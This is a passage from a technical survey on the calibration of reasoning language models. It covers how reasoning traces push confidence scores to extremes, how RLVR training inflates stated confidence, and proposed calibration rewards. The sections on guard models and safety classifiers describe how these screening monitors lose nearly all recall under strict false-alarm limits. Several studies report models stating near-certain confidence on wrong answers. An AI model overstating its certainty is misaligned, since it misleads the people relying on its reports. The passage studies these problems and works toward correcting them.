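In an invented set of 1,000 safe and 1,000 unsafe texts, a 1% limit allows ten false alarms. Without reasoning, a model flags 100 safe texts at the default threshold. Only ten of them score above 0.9, as do 400 unsafe texts, so raising the threshold to 0.9 meets the limit with 40% recall. With reasoning, the model flags only 50 safe texts, but they all score about 0.99 and are evenly mixed with 800 unsafe texts. Cutting the false alarms to ten means discarding four-fifths of that group. That leaves 160 unsafe texts, or 16% recall, even though the model makes half as many false alarms with reasoning at the default threshold.

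The original Llama-3-8B shows a mild version of this on the safety data. Without reasoning, it wrongly flagged 1,095 safe texts. With reasoning, it corrected 705 of these errors but wrongly flagged 63 other safe texts, for a total of 453. Its average recall at a 1% false positive rate still fell.

### When reasoning improves strict recall

CovidQA, a set of questions about Covid-19, is the clearest exception. At a 1% false-positive rate, reasoning raised recall there from 26.6% to 70.6% for QwQ-32B, from 44.0% to 79.6% for K2-Think, and from 36.2% to 79.4% for the distilled DeepSeek-R1.

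Chegini and colleagues point to how few false alarms QwQ-32B made on this set. With reasoning on, it wrongly flagged only 2.4% of the faithful answers at the default threshold, so reaching 1% meant removing a little over half of those false alarms. On the safety sets, its false alarm rate averaged 17.3%, so reaching 1% meant removing about 94% of them.

A low false-alarm rate at the default threshold helps but doesn't guarantee high recall under a stricter limit. On XSTest, a safety set, QwQ-32B with reasoning wrongly flagged 5.2% of safe texts at the default threshold. When false alarms were limited to 1%, its recall was 25.6% with reasoning and 91.0% without. At a 3% limit, recall with reasoning rose to 92.3%, so a small number of safe texts with very high scores must have caused nearly all of the loss. Reasoning doesn't help every model on CovidQA either. It lowered Lynx-8B's recall from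 68.8% to 57.4%.

The study's title originally stated that reasoning "can hurt" recall at critical operating points. The version that Chegini and colleagues presented at a conference in March 2026 used "hurts" instead, but the earlier wording fits these results better.

### Averaging the scores and asking for certainty

The simplest fix Chegini and colleagues tried was to run a model with and without reasoning and average the two scores. Suppose two texts both score 1 with reasoning, but 0.8 and 0.3 without it. Their averages are 0.9 and 0.65, so they are no longer tied. When nearly every reasoning score is 0 or 1, that score determines which texts go in the upper group, and the score without reasoning determines their order within it. Scoring without reasoning requires no generated text, so it adds little computation to a reasoning run.

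On CovidQA, averaging gave QwQ-32B a recall of 79.2% at the strict limit, better than either mode alone. Averaging helped less on safety. In the five ordinary models, its recall was always higher than that of reasoning alone, but ranged from 3.1 points below direct answers (Qwen2.5-32B) to 1.3 points above them (Qwen2.5-14B). Its accuracy was within about one point of the better mode or above it. For safety screening, averaging therefore keeps most of the accuracy of reasoning and loses little of the direct score's recall.

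The researchers also told models to answer "unsafe" only if their certainty met a threshold, which ranged from 60% to 99%. With reasoning on, a 90% threshold raised recall at the strict limit on ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts, from 21.5% to 40.1% in QwQ-32B and from 35.9% to 55.0% in K2-Think. Direct answers gained less from the instruction but remained better overall. The instruction probably works by changing the verdicts in some traces to "safe", so that they no longer produce confident false alarms.

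### Token scores and stated scores

Chegini and colleagues also compared token scores with stated confidence in QwQ-32B, using one prompt that asked for a label and a number from 0 to 100.

| Recall at 1% false positives, safety | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Token score | 30.6% | 16.8% |
| Stated score | 10.0% | 15.5% |

The stated score had zero recall on five of the nine test sets with reasoning off and on four with it on, even though the two scores ranked texts similarly, with an average correlation above 0.8. The researchers attribute this to the small number of different values that a model writes. If it gives a confidence of 95 to 3% of safe texts and to most unsafe ones, no threshold can flag only a third of those safe texts. The threshold has to exclude every text scored 95, including most of the unsafe ones, so recall collapses.

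Chegini and colleagues conclude that token scores are much better when the limit on false alarms is strict. Their results support this for direct answers, but with reasoning on, the token score and the stated score have almost the same average, and the stated score did better on three of the nine sets. The prompt also affects the results. With reasoning on, QwQ-32B's token score had a recall of 16.8% when the prompt asked for a confidence and 8.1% under the main prompt, which didn't.

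A classification test of newer models suggests that reasoning can also make stated confidence less informative. *AstroAlertBench* (2026) had models classify astronomical alerts and rate their own answers. Claude Opus 4.7 without thinking had the strongest correlation between confidence and correctness of all the models tested. With thinking, it was considerably more accurate but gave uniformly high confidence on easy and difficult alerts. GPT-5.4 kept a useful spread of ratings in both of its configurations, so the effect doesn't occur in every model.

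### Guard models in 2026

*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) later found similarly extreme scores in a study of guards for text and images, the models that screen prompts and replies for harmful content. The reasoning guard put 99.8% of its scores at zero or one, and it kept only about a tenth of its recall at a 1% false-positive rate. A guard trained on labels alone had an expected calibration error of 4.3%, which a simple rescaling reduced to 1.5%.

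Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, trained two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on the same data, one to write a reasoning trace before the label and one to write only the label. Their average F1 scores were nearly the same, at 81.35 and 81.42 out of 100. Chegini and colleagues, using the same collection of training examples, had found that reasoning raised their fine-tuned model's accuracy by almost four points. But they tested direct answers by switching off reasoning in a model that had learned from traces, which may put direct answers at a disadvantage. Na trained a separate model to answer directly, so Na's comparison is more useful to an office choosing between the two approaches.

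Na also compared a reasoning guard with a small classifier of 395 million parameters. At a 1% false-positive rate, the classifier had 44.8% recall and the reasoning guard had 10.1%. The two have different architectures, so reasoning may not account for the whole gap.

Two further tests suggest that the trace rarely changes the guard's verdict. When Na generated new traces and took a majority vote, the verdict changed on about 5% of inputs. A simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations also gave the harmful class about the same probability, 0.67, early in the trace and at the end. These results could still be consistent with the label probability that climbed from 9% to 99%, if the model usually favours a verdict early on and the trace then makes the label token more certain. Na's averages could also hide the minority of cases in which a trace leads the model to a false alarm.

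Removing the reasoning trace doesn't guarantee usable scores, because direct classifiers can be overconfident too. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) measured how often guard models were wrong with a confidence above 90%. Qwen3Guard, one of the most accurate direct classifiers in the comparison, made such errors much more often than LLaDA-Guard, the study's own model, which scores a text under each class.

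### A separate judge for security alerts

Khanna, Nandan and colleagues (2026), at the security company CrowdStrike, encountered this problem in a working system. In *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models*, they trained Nemotron-3-Nano, a 30-billion-parameter model, to classify alerts from Windows computers as malicious or benign. An analyst needs about an hour for each alert, and the team that supplied the data handles nearly a million events in a quarter. The company would like to close harmless alerts automatically and move real attacks to the front of the queue.

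The model was trained on its own successful traces and then with RLVR. Its traces typically ended with the verdict, so the label token was subject to the implicit answer conditioning that Welch and colleagues describe. Khanna and colleagues call the label probability useless as a confidence signal but don't report the recall it would have given.

The calibrator is a second copy of Nemotron-3-Nano, trained as a judge. It reads the alert, the trace and the label, then outputs "correct" or "incorrect", and its confidence comes from the probabilities of those two words. Its training data came from four runs of the first model on each of 388,336 alerts with human labels. An untrained judge's confidence stayed close to 0.73 on nearly every alert, so no threshold met the required precision and recall was zero.

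Analysts were willing to close alerts automatically at 98% precision and to prioritise them at 99%. Khanna and colleagues chose thresholds on two weeks of alerts and applied them unchanged to the following week. Their baseline was the same base model trained to give only a label. Each cell shows precision, then recall, in per cent.

| System and threshold | Two weeks used to set thresholds | Following week |
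| --- | --- | --- |
| Label only, benign, strict | 98.9 / 7.2 | 98.3 / 21.8 |
| Label only, benign, medium | 95.7 / 85.1 | 89.2 / 75.6 |
| Reasoning with judge, benign, strict | 98.0 / 80.0 | 90.8 / 64.8 |
| Label only, malicious, strict | 99.0 / 23.8 | 98.3 / 34.7 |
| Reasoning with judge, malicious, strict | 99.0 / 46.5 | 98.9 / 53.0 |

The test week provides no clear evidence that reasoning with a judge is better at picking out benign alerts. The study's headline result is a rise in benign recall from 21.8% to 64.8%, but the reasoning system was also much less precise. Of every 1,000 alerts closed in the test week, about 92 would have been real threats under the reasoning system, compared with 17 under the baseline. At its medium threshold, the baseline had nearly the same precision as the reasoning system and higher recall, 75.6%. The result for malicious alerts is stronger, because both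 precision and recall improved.

Khanna and colleagues attribute the drop in benign precision to the reasoning model's accuracy, which fell 4.4 points between the two periods. The baseline with its strict threshold lost only 0.6 points of precision. They attribute the judge's success to reading the full trace, but they didn't test a judge that saw only the alert and the label. Such a judge might do almost as well after training on so many labelled alerts.

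### Setting the limit directly

An office can also set its threshold from recent harmless cases. *ConformalGuard* (2026) applies this idea, known as conformal calibration, to email classifiers. The user freezes the whole system, including its prompt, and scores n fresh legitimate emails. A new email with score s then gets a p-value:

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s\}}{n + 1}$$

An email's p-value is roughly the share of legitimate emails that look at least as suspicious. If the system acts only when p is at most 0.01, the expected false-positive rate is at most 1%, provided that new legitimate emails resemble the ones used for calibration. With n legitimate calibration emails, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a 1% limit requires at least 99 of them. Setting the limit requires no examples of the rare class, although measuring recall does.

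With Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, the method cut the false-positive rate from 4.0% to 0.8% but lowered recall by 6.3 points. With GPT-4o giving one fixed answer per email, recall fell by an unacceptable amount. Averaging three runs, which allows more distinct scores, gave 73.2% recall at a false-positive rate of 0.5%.

The method controls false alarms but can't improve how the classifier ranks emails. A reasoning trace can push scores to 1, and if more than 1% of legitimate emails get that maximum score, no new email can reach a p-value of 0.01, so the system never acts. *ConformalGuard* recommends rejecting a classifier whose recall is too low at the required false-alarm limit, and recalibrating after any change to the model or prompt.

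## How rewarding only correct answers raises confidence, and training that corrects it

No threshold can separate right answers from wrong ones when both have confidence scores of 1, so a more lasting fix would change how the model is trained. Much of a reasoning model's training is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards right answers regardless of how confident the model was.

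### How RLVR works

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used RLVR algorithm, repeats four steps:

1. The model writes several responses to the same question, often eight, each with its own trace and answer.
2. A program checks each answer and gives the response a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The algorithm turns each reward into an "advantage", which compares the response with the rest of its group.
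4. It adjusts the model so that every token in a response with a positive advantage becomes more probable, and every token in a response with a negative one less probable.

If response i has reward rᵢ, and the group's rewards have mean m and standard deviation σ, the advantage is:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{\sigma}$$

Suppose two of eight responses are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct response has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the question has no effect on the model.

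These steps don't reward the model for expressing doubt. An answer full of caveats gets the same reward as the same answer stated flatly. "I don't know" gets 0, like a wrong answer, so a guess with a 10% chance of being right has a higher expected reward. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Hindsight*, call this the "hindsight trap" because the update depends on how an attempt turned out and not on the outcome the model would have predicted. A wrong answer gets the same correction whether the model would have rated it doubtful or certain.

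Reasoning models attempt more questions. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) counts the factual questions that several models left unanswered. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct left 2,492, a model of the same family fine-tuned on DeepSeek R1's traces left 76, and one trained with reinforcement learning left 63. Accuracy on the questions they all attempted stayed at about 17%. Imitating traces was therefore enough to produce almost all of the change, though the traces came from R1, which was itself trained with reinforcement learning.

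### Confidence before and after RLVR

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tracked the confidence of Qwen3-8B, a 2025 model, during GRPO training on mathematics. The model ran in non-thinking mode, so it began training without its usual long reasoning traces. Its mean confidence, computed from token probabilities, rose from 0.88 to above 0.98, and the variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. Overconfidence error, a version of ECE that counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

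Other measures from the same training give a less uniform picture. The figures below are averages over five mathematics tests, before and after GRPO.

| Measure | Token probabilities | Stated confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy (%) | 49.0 → 60.4 | 46.4 → 57.4 |
| ECE | 0.311 → 0.248 | 0.435 → 0.372 |
| Overconfidence error | 0.312 → 0.362 | 0.426 → 0.363 |
| AUROC | 0.796 → 0.749 | 0.609 → 0.532 |

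ECE fell for both kinds of confidence because accuracy rose by 11 points. Overconfidence error rose for token probabilities but fell for stated confidence. Only AUROC got worse for both kinds, so the loss of ranking quality is the most consistent result.

The rise in overconfidence error is also hard to interpret. The published formula omits some of the bins that ECE includes, so overconfidence error should never exceed ECE. Yet the trained model's overconfidence error is 0.362 and its ECE is 0.248. Ma and colleagues may have averaged over the overconfident bins alone. If so, the figure can rise even when fewer answers fall into those bins.

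Two other studies show the effect on stated confidence more clearly. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-7B, a 2024 model, with RLVR on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one paragraph. *CALIBER*, from Cohere Labs, trained a 7B and a 30B model on mathematics problems with numerical answers (BigMathDigits). After RLVR, the ECE of stated confidence almost equals the error rate in each case, a sign that the models claimed nearly 100% confidence in almost every answer:

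| Model and test | Error rate | ECE | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 0.370 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, average of six other tests | 0.461 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Cohere 7B, BigMathDigits | 0.211 | 0.211 | 0.502 |
| Cohere 30B, BigMathDigits | 0.167 | 0.162 | 0.528 |
| Cohere 30B, GPQA | 0.401 | 0.400 | 0.503 |

Before RLVR, AUROC on BigMathDigits was 0.644 for the 7B model and 0.609 for the 30B model, so their stated confidence gave a little information about which answers were wrong. RLVR removed nearly all of that information.

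RLVR's effect on ECE depends on how much it improves accuracy. On HotpotQA, accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0% and ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.37. On the six other tests, accuracy hardly changed and ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

### Two theoretical explanations

Ma and colleagues offer a proof that RLVR leads to overconfidence. For a question x, let Y⁺ be the set of responses with the right answer and π(y | x) the probability that the model writes response y. RLVR maximises the expected accuracy:

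$$J_{\text{acc}} = \sum_{y \in Y^{+}} \pi(y \mid x)$$

They state that every optimal model gives a single response a probability of 1. This is too strong, because if two responses are correct, giving each a probability of 0.5 also makes the probabilities of correct responses sum to 1, as does any other mixture of correct responses. In the detailed proof in their appendix, they accept this and reach the stated conclusion only for solutions at a corner of the set of possible distributions.

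A model that maximizes a reward for correct answers alone puts all its probability on correct responses, so if a training question has only one right answer, repeated runs will always agree on it. That certainty is justified on the training question but may not be on new ones. Ma and colleagues argue that a model's probabilities change gradually as its input changes, whereas the right answer can change abruptly. A model that is certain about a report of smoke may therefore be just as certain about a nearly identical report of sparks, which needs a different code. This explains how overconfidence can arise but not how common it will be, since that depends on how closely new questions resemble the training set.

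The same study also argues that accuracy and calibration pull an overconfident model in opposite directions, which would explain why joint training can cost accuracy. Let R be 1 for a right response and 0 for a wrong one, and let φ be the response's confidence. The argument assumes that average confidence c exceeds accuracy, and that right responses tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones. Training for accuracy moves probability towards right responses, which raises average confidence. Training for calibration has to lower it, and does so by moving probability away from confident responses, which are more often right. If ℓ is the calibration loss, the alignment between the two gradients is:

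$$-\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial c}\,\mathrm{Cov}(R, \phi)$$

Under the assumptions, both factors are positive, so the result is negative and the gradients conflict.

However, the derivation treats accuracy as fixed when it computes the calibration gradient. Suppose a model is right in 40% of its attempts at a question, with an average confidence of 0.95 when it is right and 0.85 when it is wrong. Its overall confidence is 0.89, 0.49 above its accuracy. If training moves a tenth of the total probability from wrong responses to right ones, accuracy rises to 50% and confidence to 0.90. The gap shrinks to 0.40, so the step that raised accuracy also improved calibration, even though both assumptions hold.

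This is true in general if the loss is the squared gap between confidence and accuracy. With accuracy t free to change, the alignment becomes:

$$2(c - t)\,\bigl(\mathrm{Var}(R) - \mathrm{Cov}(R, \phi)\bigr)$$

The covariance equals Var(R) times the difference in average confidence between correct and incorrect responses. That difference is at most 1, so for an overconfident model the alignment is never negative. The theory therefore doesn't show that training for both goals must reduce accuracy.

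### A reward for admitted doubt

Damani and colleagues changed the reward itself. In their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), the model writes a trace, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence c between 0 and 1. With z = 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is:

$$R = z - (c - z)^2$$

The subtracted term is the Brier score of that one answer. A right answer earns 1 − (1 − c)², and a wrong one earns −c². If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is:

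$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p\,\bigl[1 - (1-c)^2\bigr] - (1-p)\,c^2 = 2pc - c^2 = p^2 - (c - p)^2$$

The penalty (c − p)² is zero when the model's stated confidence, c, equals its true chance of being right, p. The remaining term, p², increases with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

The expected rewards for a question with p = 0.3 show that both parts of the reward are necessary. The last column replaces the Brier score with the logarithmic score, another common proper score.

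| Behaviour | Correctness only (RLVR) | Brier penalty only | RLCR | Correctness with log score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best answer, states 0.95 | 0.30 | −0.63 | −0.33 | −1.81 |
| Best answer, states 0.30 | 0.30 | −0.21 | 0.09 | −0.31 |
| Deliberately wrong answer, states 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

RLVR rewards an answer the same whether the model states its confidence honestly or overstates it. With the Brier penalty alone, the model would do best by giving a wrong answer on purpose and stating zero confidence. RLCR combines the correctness reward with the Brier penalty, so the model does best by giving the answer it thinks most likely and stating its confidence honestly. Using the log score instead of the Brier penalty fails because the log score's penalties have no upper limit. Unless the best answer has at least a 65% chance of being right, a deliberately wrong answer earns a higher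 reward. Damani and colleagues prove that bounded proper scores avoid this problem if the correctness reward has enough weight.

"Beyond Binary Rewards" compares two ways of training Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, many of which were missing one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer. RLVR rewards only correct answers, while RLCR also rewards accurate confidence estimates. RLCR had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.03, compared with 0.37 for RLVR, and its accuracy was 62.1%, compared with 63.0%. Its AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones, was 0.69, compared with 0.50. On six other tests, RLCR's ECE was lower than RLVR's (0.21 compared with 0.46), but 0.21 is still a large error.

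Most of the improvement came from the reward rather than from writing about uncertainty. When the researchers prompted the RLVR model to analyse its doubts, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only to 0.34. When they told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE was 0.09.

The result is less impressive for selective prediction. On HotpotQA, the RLVR model's answer-token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.72, slightly higher than RLCR's stated confidence, despite an ECE of 0.36. An office with labelled examples could have set a threshold on those probabilities without new training. On mathematics, though, their AUROC was 0.52, little better than chance, compared with 0.67 for RLCR. A separate model trained to judge the RLVR model's answers did better than both, at 0.78.

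*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results on factual questions. The reward was 2c − c² for right answers and −c² for wrong ones, which is the RLCR reward multiplied out. ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049, and accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%.

### What should the stated confidence match?

RLCR compares each stated confidence with a single outcome, 0 or 1. This target is noisy because a model with a 25% chance of success will sometimes be right. GRPO already samples several responses to each question, so their average accuracy can serve as a steadier target. If two of eight responses are right, the model's success rate on that question is about 25%. But because all eight responses share this target, the model can't learn from it which ones are right.

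In decoupled calibration policy optimization (DCPO), Ma and colleagues set the confidence target halfway between the group's success rate and the response's own outcome. In this example, the target is 0.625 for a right response and 0.125 for a wrong one. The correctness reward affects only the tokens of the trace and answer, and the confidence reward affects only the tokens of the confidence statement.

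On the five mathematics tests, DCPO gave Qwen3-8B an accuracy of 60.8% and an ECE of 0.128. When the rewards were not separated, accuracy fell to 57.3% and ECE rose to 0.258. Using only the group's success rate as the target raised ECE to 0.209. Using only the response's own outcome raised ECE to 0.138 and lowered accuracy to 58.7%.

The DCPO reward has a theoretical weakness because it penalises the absolute distance from the target, which is smallest on average at the median. If the model in the example can't tell its right responses from its wrong ones, it maximises its expected reward by reporting 0.125, the target for six of the eight responses, although its true chance of being right is 0.25. A squared penalty would lead it to report 0.25. Ma and colleagues' proof for DCPO assumes a strictly proper score, which the absolute distance is not.

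*CALIBER* uses both targets without mixing them. The model states a confidence before reasoning, which training compares with the group's success rate, and another after answering, which training compares with the actual outcome. The study retrained competing methods in simplified form on the same data. These are its results for the 7B model, using the confidence stated after the answer:

| Training | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, GPQA | AUROC, GPQA |
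| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RLVR | 0.211 | 0.502 | 0.609 | 0.503 |
| RLCR | 0.092 | 0.753 | 0.149 | 0.601 |
| DCPO's mixed target | 0.059 | 0.780 | 0.127 | 0.599 |
| *CALIBER* | 0.028 | 0.806 | 0.093 | 0.585 |

The mathematics figures are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers used the same test problems to choose which version of each model to report. On the science questions in GPQA, which are a fairer test, *CALIBER* has the lowest ECE, but its AUROC of 0.585 is almost unchanged from 0.584 before the calibration training. The training lowered the model's confidence on unfamiliar, difficult questions without making it better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. The 30B model's AUROC on GPQA rose more, from 0.626 to 0.731.

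Matching each statement to its own target seems to matter most on unfamiliar material. When the researchers swapped the two targets, the 7B model's ECE on mathematics hardly changed, but ECE rose on all three other tests at both model sizes.

### Getting beyond a few high numbers

A reward can reinforce a behavior only if the model sometimes produces it. Before any calibration training, Wang and colleagues asked three models, including Qwen3-8B, to state their confidence in their mathematics answers. Fewer than 5% of responses stated a value below 0.5, though many answers were wrong. If a model writes "0.3" once in a thousand responses, training that samples eight responses per question will produce it about once every 125 questions, so the reward has few chances to reinforce it.

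Training Qwen3-8B with RLCR lowered its ECE but did not improve its AUROC. The model had shifted between a few favoured confidence values, which corrected its average confidence without separating right answers from wrong ones. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard mathematics test than on an easier one, but its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower.

To counter this overconfidence, CalibSFT adds a round of supervised fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. It samples 50 responses to each question and replaces each stated confidence with a target halfway between the question's success rate and the response's own outcome (1 if correct, 0 if wrong). Because 61% of these targets are exactly 0 or 1, it then draws equal numbers of examples for each target value. The model learns the confidence statement from every response but the reasoning only from correct ones, so it doesn't imitate its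 own mistakes. Over 16 tests, CalibSFT improved calibration and ranking with all five reinforcement-learning methods tested, with similar accuracy.

Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, avoid written numbers altogether. Their method, CREDO, reserves two tokens in the vocabulary, H for high and L for low. After the model has written its answer and an analysis of its uncertainty, the confidence is:

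$$c = \frac{P(H)}{P(H) + P(L)}$$

This readout can take any value between 0 and 1. It is also differentiable, so it is possible to calculate how a small change in each of the model's parameters would change c. Training can therefore adjust the parameters directly to reduce the squared error between c and its target. When a model samples a written number instead, the only training signal is the reward for that number.

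The finer scale is useful for selective prediction. On mathematics, Qwen3-8B's readout had 372 possible thresholds, compared with 22 for DCPO's written confidence and 15 for RLCR's. Among the 80% of answers with the highest confidence, 96.2% were right with CREDO, 94.1% with DCPO and 91.0% with RLCR. On programming tasks, CREDO and DCPO were nearly equal, at 68.6% and 67.9%.

Models that already write confidence scores can gain some of this benefit without retraining. Fan and colleagues replaced the score a model wrote with the average of the scores it might have written, weighted by their probabilities. For the GRPO model on mathematics, this raised AUROC from 0.775 to 0.864. ECE barely changed, from 0.199 to 0.192, because the averaged scores were still too high. An office with access to token probabilities and some labelled reports could correct for that with a threshold.

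### Other ways to train on doubt

Zhang and colleagues have the model predict whether each attempt will succeed before they score it, and they give extra weight to attempts where the prediction was wrong. They add no reward for confidence. On science questions, when wrongly predicted attempts counted double, 23.9% of the attempts the model expected to succeed failed by the end of training, compared with 34.2% under the original training. Giving extra weight to every failure, expected or not, reduced this share to 25.0%, so the focus on wrong predictions may explain little of the improvement.

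Guo and colleagues also trained a model to write an "uncertain" marker in its trace when its reasoning seemed unreliable. A right answer scored 5 points, or 3.5 with the marker, and a wrong answer scored −2, or 0 with the marker. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is 3.5p with the marker and 7p − 2 without it, so the marker raises the expected score when p is below about 57%. After training, 58.7% of wrong answers came with a marker, up from 38.0%. Accuracy rose from 17.7% to 28.5%, but part of this gain probably came from better formatting, since the share of responses with a proper answer line rose from 58.9% to 99.9%.

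### Does accuracy suffer?

The table compares RLCR, DCPO, *CALIBER* and CREDO with correctness-only training, using results from each method's own study. For CalibSFT, it compares five confidence-training methods started with and without it. The studies use different models and tests, so the table can't be used to rank the methods.

| Method | What it changes | Model and test | ECE | Accuracy (%) |
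| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RLCR | Adds a Brier penalty to the reward | Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 0.37 → 0.03 | 63.0 → 62.1 |
| DCPO | Separates the two rewards and mixes the targets | Qwen3-8B, five mathematics tests | 0.372 → 0.128 | 57.4 → 60.8 |
| *CALIBER* | Asks for confidence before and after reasoning | Cohere 7B, BigMathDigits | 0.211 → 0.028 | 78.9 → 78.0 |
| CalibSFT | Widens the range of stated values beforehand | Qwen3-8B, 16 tests | Lower with all five methods | Similar |
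| CREDO | Replaces the written number with a readout | Qwen3-8B, seven mathematics tests | 0.199 → 0.094 | 70.6 → 75.3 |

CREDO's figures come from one training run and its baseline's from three, so its gain in accuracy is less certain than it looks. Part of that gain comes from giving more weight to attempts whose outcome differed from the readout, and without this weighting accuracy was 72.1%. In the DCPO row, asking for a confidence statement seems to have lowered the baseline's accuracy, because the same GRPO model scored 60.4% without that request. DCPO therefore kept the accuracy of ordinary RLVR but didn't improve on it.

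RLCR loses some accuracy in most comparisons. Damani and colleagues found a loss of less than one point, as did *CALIBER* on mathematics. Fan and colleagues, using Qwen3-8B, found losses of 2.4 points on mathematics and 2.8 on programming. In Ma and colleagues' tests on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, RLCR scored 32.8% and GRPO scored 40.0%. However, the competition has only 30 problems, so the difference is about two problems.

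The loss of accuracy can be much larger outside the training domain. In *CALIBER*, a 30B model trained on mathematics scored 42.8% on GPQA with RLCR, 59.9% with RLVR and 58.0% with the paper's own method. Supervised fine-tuning carries a similar risk. When Damani and colleagues fine-tuned their model before RLCR on 500 examples with uncertainty analyses written by DeepSeek R1, its accuracy on tests outside mathematics was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for RLCR alone.

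None of these studies tested a long-tailed classification task. The closest task was multiple-choice questions such as GPQA, which have a few options and no rare classes. In principle, RLCR could score a separate confidence for each code in an incident report. But a label that appears in fewer than one report in 10,000 would turn up, on average, less than once in 39 batches of 256, so the model would have few chances to learn when confidence in that label is justified.

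### Predicting when people will disagree

Unlike in mathematics, two competent people may also choose different codes for the same incident. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2026), Ni, Fan and colleagues tested whether models can predict such disagreement. They asked each model what share of annotators would choose a given label in tasks covering hate speech, emotions in online posts, and preferences between chatbot replies. They compared DeepSeek-R1 and smaller models trained on its traces with instruct models built on the same base models, at five sizes from 8 to 671 billion parameters.

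On items where at least a third of annotators disagreed with the majority, the reasoning models' estimates were closer to the real split in only 18% of 50 comparisons. On random samples, where people mostly agreed, the results were mixed. Step-by-step prompting improved on the instruct models' direct answers in 70% of comparisons on the disputed items, so reasoning itself is unlikely to be the cause of the reasoning models' poor estimates.

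Ni and colleagues suspect that RLVR weakens uncertainty estimates, because it trains models on tasks with one right answer. In the traces they sampled, the reasoning models usually treated the annotation guidelines as something everyone would apply the same way, while the instruct models considered people's different backgrounds. However, all the reasoning models except the largest were trained to imitate R1's traces, so the study can't separate the effects of RLVR and imitation. ModernBERT, a small model fine-tuned on thousands of human annotations, gave the closest estimates for disputed items on four of the five datasets.

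The study treats calibration and predicting disagreement as separate abilities. If 60% of annotators choose a label and the majority decides what counts as right, a model that gives the label 100% confidence is perfectly calibrated, even though its confidence doesn't reflect the disagreement. In MADE, the two abilities largely coincide, because each report appears to have only one annotator. A code that 60% of coders would assign matches the record about 60% of the time, so a calibrated model should give it a confidence of 0.6. A model trained with the RLCR reward could in principle learn this from the recorded codes alone, since p covers every reason an answer might not match the record, including that the coder chose differently.

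## What models say about their own confidence on hard questions

An office can't get token probabilities from GPT-5, but it can ask the model to state its confidence. Two studies from 2025 seem to disagree about how far to trust the reply. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, found that reasoning models state their confidence more accurately than instruct models do. Mei and colleagues found that reasoning models are typically overconfident and often state confidence above 85% for wrong answers.

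Both findings can be true, because the first study compares reasoning models with instruct models, while the second compares reasoning models with perfect calibration. The studies also use different questions and different methods to elicit confidence, and both differences affect the results.

### Reasoning models and their instruct siblings

Yoon and colleagues compared six reasoning models with the instruct versions of the same four model families, all with about 32 billion parameters. They prompted each model to work out an answer, assess its confidence and then choose one of ten phrases, from "Almost no chance" to "Almost certain", each covering a tenth of the probability scale. Each model answered 1,000 questions from each of six sets. Two of the sets, TriviaQA and NonambigQA, contain factual questions on which reasoning adds little accuracy, so a difference in calibration is less likely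 to result from better answers. The other four are the mathematical and non-mathematical parts of MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA, two collections of hard multiple-choice questions.

The table shows results on the factual questions for three pairs of models, with the instruct model first in each pair. R1-Distill-Qwen is a Qwen2.5 model trained to reason by imitating DeepSeek R1.

| Pair | TriviaQA accuracy (%) | TriviaQA ECE | TriviaQA AUROC | NonambigQA accuracy (%) | NonambigQA ECE | NonambigQA AUROC |
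| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 → R1-Distill-Qwen | 71.8 → 72.7 | 0.129 → 0.042 | 0.769 → 0.782 | 51.7 → 49.1 | 0.297 → 0.195 | 0.720 → 0.749 |
| GLM-4 → GLM-Z1 | 81.4 → 82.4 | 0.084 → 0.029 | 0.675 → 0.777 | 64.0 → 57.0 | 0.246 → 0.209 | 0.643 → 0.721 |
| EXAONE-3.5 → EXAONE-Deep | 71.5 → 68.7 | 0.130 → 0.104 | 0.749 → 0.763 | 51.1 → 45.2 | 0.302 → 0.288 | 0.721 → 0.743 |

On NonambigQA, all three reasoning models were less accurate but better calibrated than their non-reasoning counterparts. On TriviaQA, the instruct version of Qwen2.5 used the two highest confidence phrases for more than 80% of its answers. R1-Distill-Qwen used more of the scale, though it rarely stated confidence below 55%.

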